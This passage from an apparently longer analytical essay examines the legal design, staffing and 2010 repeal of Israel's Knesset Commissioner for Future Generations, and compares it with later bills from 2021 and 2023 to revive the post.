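The list does not include ordinary private companies. A commissioner investigating what a factory was releasing into a river would have had to ask the ministry that regulated the factory, and would have received only the information the ministry had.

The brochure's English translation of the section makes the power look weaker than it was. In it, the commissioner may "request" information from a body "being investigated". The Hebrew verb means "demand", and the Hebrew text refers to an audited body, which is any body the Comptroller has authority to inspect, whether or not anyone suspects it of wrongdoing.

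### Grounds for refusal

The minister responsible for a body's field could order it to withhold information that might endanger state security, foreign relations or public safety. The body still had to release any harmless part of the material. Only the minister could make this decision, so a planning authority could not withhold information on security grounds by itself. But the minister only had to find that disclosure might cause harm, and the chapter did not assign anyone to review that finding.

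Prohibitions on disclosure in other laws also applied to the commissioner, so if a statute made tax files secret, for instance, he could not demand them. The section's last clause preserved the government's separate duty to inform parliament and its committees, so a committee could still use its own authority to seek information that a minister had refused to give the commissioner.

The chapter set no deadline for answering a demand and no penalty for ignoring one. The commissioner could presumably complain to a committee or name the ministry in his annual report, but either step depended on Knesset members taking an interest.

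At the November 2010 hearing, according to the Knesset minutes, Shoham still called the power very significant and said it had been influential in environmental matters. He also said that the Research and Information Center did not have it. Levin thought that by then the center did, and he considered the point settled after the committee's legal adviser, Arbel Astrahan, confirmed this.

Shoham gave no example of a document he obtained this way, so it is hard to judge how much the power achieved. Levin's answer was also incomplete, because the center still could not use the power until a member made a request.

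### Choosing and removing a commissioner

Section 33, headed "independence", is a single sentence that requires the commissioner to be guided only by professional considerations. The more practical protections are in sections 36 to 48.

To fill the post, the Speaker first appointed a public committee of six. Three were the chairs of parliament's House Committee, science and technology committee and State Control Committee, which deals with the Comptroller's work. The House Committee chose the other three, who had to be academics with expertise in different fields on the commissioner's list. The public committee had to recommend at least two candidates, and each needed at least four votes, which required the support of at least one politician and one academic. The Speaker then chose one of them, and the House Committee had to approve the choice.

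Besides the degree and experience described earlier, a candidate had to be an Israeli citizen and resident, with no conviction that made him unfit for the job. He also had to have stayed out of political life and party membership for two years. People who paid no party dues and took no part in a party's institutions did not count as members. The ban on politics continued through the commissioner's term and for a year afterwards, although the brochure's garbled translation seems to apply it only after he left office.

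The Speaker could remove a commissioner only with the House Committee's consent, and only for conduct unbecoming the position, permanent inability to do the job, or a conviction that made him unfit to continue. Both the Speaker and the committee had to hear him first. If he faced criminal proceedings for an offence of that kind, the House Committee could propose his suspension by a majority of its members, and the Speaker then had to suspend him. The full Knesset had no part in removal, so Akerman and Garma overstate the protection when they write that only a decision of the Knesset could remove him.

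An unpopular opinion was not a ground for removal. But the term lasted five years, and section 41 let the Speaker reappoint the commissioner any number of times, so a commissioner who wanted to stay had a reason not to annoy the Speaker.

The House Committee's chair presided over the public committee, and the House Committee itself chose the academics, approved the appointment, consented to any removal and decided how many staff the commissioner would have. This was a reasonable safeguard against a Speaker acting alone, but it offered much less protection against a parliamentary majority that had turned against the post, since a majority can normally rely on the support of the House Committee.

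### Three half-time posts

Section 43 gave the commissioner a separate line in parliament's budget but did not specify an amount. Section 44 left the House Committee to set suitable working conditions and provide professional and administrative staff, with no minimum number. The commissioner could also call on other Knesset employees when needed.

Shoham described the result to the House Committee's subcommittee in June 2003. According to the Knesset minutes, he had asked an organisational consultant what the office needed and had drawn up a proposal that he considered close to minimal. The House Committee cut it. He was told that the country was under siege and had no money, and that he only wanted to look after his own office and official car. (He did not have an official car, he added, unfortunately.)

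The commissioner was left with three half-time posts for the twelve fields. One person covered the environment, another covered education and health, and the third coordinated everything. Formally, nobody was responsible for the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology, or science and development.

Shoham asked the subcommittee to make the three posts full-time and to add a secretary and a legal trainee. He said all of this would fit within his existing budget. The separate budget line protected him less than it might seem to, because he still needed permission to spend the money on staff.

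Omri Sharon, the chairman, was wary of approving a trainee. Shoham could supervise one because he was a jurist, but the next commissioner might not be, and Sharon wanted a structure that would last beyond Shoham's tenure. Shoham said the approval would lapse when he left. Sharon asked for the requests in writing so that he could take them to the House Committee.

Shoham said the office would not have done a hundredth of its work without free help from outside researchers, including people at the Technion and Tel Aviv University. Sharon saw a danger that these institutions would use the office to promote their own views in parliament. Shoham answered that he checked their material and often disagreed with it, and that on the Gulf of Eilat he had received several conflicting opinions on every question. That is some reassurance, but three half-time specialists could hardly check everything a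 university department sent them, especially in fields where the office had no specialist.

By October 2006 the office had six posts, including the commissioner's own. Shoham told the House Committee that it cost 2.3 million shekels, while Avigdor Yitzhaki, who chaired the governing coalition, said he had found 5 million in the next year's budget. When a member asked about the difference, the chair referred him to parliament's officials, and the Knesset minutes contain no explanation. Both figures were above the "between one and two million" that Rubinstein had proposed in 2000.

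### The empty post

Under section 40 of the law, parliament was to appoint a new commissioner between ninety and thirty days before the serving commissioner's term ended, but only "as far as possible". The first appointment was late. The amendment allowed six months from the day it took effect, until roughly September 2001, but Shoham was not appointed until that November.

On 30 October 2006 the House Committee discussed a bill by Yitzhaki to abolish the post. Shelly Yachimovich told the committee that parliament was breaking the law because it should have appointed a successor by 28 October. Dalia Itzik, the Speaker, replied that Yachimovich had her facts wrong and that the date was 28 November. They seem to have been talking about different dates, since Shoham's term ended on 28 November and the deadline for naming his successor fell about thirty days earlier. Yachimovich was therefore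 right about the timetable, though she omitted the qualifier "as far as possible".

No public committee had met. Ruhama Avraham, who chaired the House Committee and would have presided over the public committee, said she could not convene a body that the Speaker had not appointed. Itzik, the Speaker, had decided against appointing one. She said a war had taken up people's attention that year, but she plainly did not want a successor anyway. She thought the commissioner's salary and the bills for outside consultants were far too high. She had also consulted Avraham Poraz, one of the law's six original sponsors, and said he had told her it was a failure.

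The phrase "as far as possible" might excuse a delay of some weeks during a war. It is harder to read as permission for a Speaker who disliked the post to leave it empty, since it qualifies only the timetable, and section 31 still required the Knesset to have a commissioner. But the chapter had no provision for a Speaker who did nothing. It was stricter about unexpected vacancies. If a commissioner died or resigned mid-term, the Knesset had 45 days to replace him, without the qualification "as far as possible".

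Section 48 offered a way to keep the office running by requiring the Speaker to name a member of the commissioner's staff as substitute, with all the commissioner's powers, until a new commissioner took over. Reuven Rivlin, Itzik's predecessor as Speaker, suggested a temporary appointment while parliament reconsidered the law. Avraham doubted that it made sense to appoint someone only to remove them again.

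Yitzhaki wanted the committee to waive the 45-day waiting period for his bill. He argued that parliament should act now because appointing a new commissioner would tie it to that person for five years. He said he wanted to replace the office quickly with something more efficient. Yachimovich said she had looked for that intention in the bill and not found it. Rivlin said parliament had worked on the law for more than a year and a half and should take the same care over repealing it.

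Shoham had spoken at the start but missed most of this discussion. Committee member Yaakov Margi had asked for the commissioner's people to leave so that everyone could speak freely, and Avraham agreed. Zehava Galon objected that the committee let lobbyists stay in the room. Shoham was in a weak position to insist on a commissioner's right to attend, because the minutes list him as a former commissioner and he told members that he was on retirement leave. The committee granted the waiver by 15 votes to 4.

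Yitzhaki, the coalition chairman, assumed that a commissioner would be hard to remove once appointed, which suggests that the fixed term protected whoever held the post. The post was vulnerable between commissioners, when the Speaker could abandon it without dismissing anyone.

### A one-line repeal

Yitzhaki's bill did not repeal the chapter, which was still in force four years later. By then, little of the office remained. Akerman and Garma report that after Shoham's term ended, parliament moved some of his staff to other Knesset jobs and dismissed others.

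The repeal bill that Levin and Gafni brought to the House Committee on 23 November 2010 had one operative line, which cancelled chapter 8 of the Knesset Law. Gafni based his case partly on the vacancy, arguing that parliament was breaking its own law and should repeal it because parliament ought to obey the laws it makes. Parliament had caused this embarrassment itself and could equally have ended it by appointing a commissioner.

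Rachel Adatto gave a different reason and said that her party, Kadima, also supported the repeal. She said that in the ten years since the law had passed, members had become far more alert to the environment, the environment ministry had grown stronger, and environmental groups had become more active in committees. She said she didn't need another body to make her think ahead. That may well have been true of Adatto, who sat on a committee that dealt with such matters, but her argument has little bearing on pensions or education, which the commissioner had also covered.

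Horowitz tried to save the post by offering to weaken the commissioner's security of tenure. One change he put forward, taken from a proposal by the students' union and environmental groups, would have let each new Knesset replace the commissioner. He said the job required harmony, and he acknowledged that personal matters might lie behind the attempts at repeal. Under the change, a new Speaker would not have had to keep a predecessor's choice, but the commissioner would have been tied to the electoral cycle and so to the short-term pressures the post was supposed to offset. Levin told the students' union that its proposal, which also included a public council to guide the commissioner, was much worse than the existing law.

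The committee approved the repeal by four votes to one and sent it to its first reading. According to Akerman and Garma, the Knesset removed the chapter from the law in December 2010. The remaining readings therefore took at most a little over five weeks, whereas Lapid's bill had taken most of a year. Akerman and Garma also describe a compromise that moved the Commission's staff to the Research and Information Center. They date the break-up of the staff to the years after 2006, so it is unclear how many people moved.

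### Attempts to bring it back

Several Knesset members have since tried to re-create the post. Miki Haimovich tabled bills in two successive parliaments, and the Knesset bill of December 2021 described itself as essentially similar to hers. Boaz Toporovsky and Alon Tal tabled a rather different bill, which Naama Lazimi reintroduced on 29 May 2023. None of the earlier versions had become law by then. Tal had signed bills of both designs in the same parliament, which suggests that supporters cared more about having such a body than about its exact form.

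| | 2001 law | 2021 bill | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Six-member committee recommends; Speaker appoints with House Committee approval | Seven-member committee recommends two to four candidates to the Speaker | Five experts recommend; state president appoints |
| Term | Five years, renewable | Seven years, once only | Seven years, once only |
| Removal | Speaker with House Committee consent | Speaker with House Committee consent, or a majority of all members of the Knesset | President with consent of the State Control Committee |
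| Budget | Separate line in the Knesset's budget | Finance Committee decides, on the commissioner's proposal | Finance Committee decides, on the proposal of the head of the new body |
| Information | Any audited body must supply it | Any minister must supply it | Whatever the Freedom of Information Law allows, without a fee |
| Time to study a bill | Reasonable time, at the committee chair's discretion | No provision | No power to delay legislation |

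Both bills set a single seven-year term, which would have removed the temptation to please whoever decided on reappointment. In other respects the 2021 bill was less protective than the original law. It would have let a majority of all Knesset members remove the commissioner on the House Committee's proposal, and it listed no grounds for removal. It also set no deadline for appointing a successor, so a Speaker could have left the post vacant, as happened in 2006.

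The bill's information clause was very strong by comparison. A minister would have had to hand over any document the commissioner asked for, by the commissioner's deadline, with no exception for state security. But the bill put the commissioner's staff under a duty of secrecy, which the 2001 chapter had not done. It also limited the post to people qualified to sit on the Supreme Court. That was a strange choice after the 2010 hearing, where Levin had worried about a former judge bringing judicial activism into parliament and Shoham had said that the next commissioner should be a professor of ecology.

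The 2023 bill drew more on the Commission's history. It proposed a council with its own legal personality, much like the public corporation that Lapid's side had given up in 2000. The state president would appoint both the selection committee and the head of the council, so the Speaker could no longer leave the post vacant. If the head could not serve, a substitute could fill in for up to six months while the president found a new head. The council could also address the government and, with the court's permission, the Supreme Court; in 2010 Levin had asked why only parliament, and not the judges, needed such a body.

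In exchange, the council would have had less power. It could have obtained only the information available under the Freedom of Information Law, and the bill expressly barred it from delaying committee meetings and regulations as well as legislation. Its opinions would have set out a range of consequences without taking a side, which answered Levin's main complaint. The sponsors evidently thought parliament would more readily accept an independent body that could not obstruct anyone.

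Akerman and Garma recommend almost the opposite. They would place a new commission under the prime minister's office instead of the Knesset and let it require ministries to carry out its plans. Such a commission could achieve far more than Shoham's office if the prime minister wanted it to. But the prime minister would approve its goals and have the same reasons as any other politician to put the next election first.
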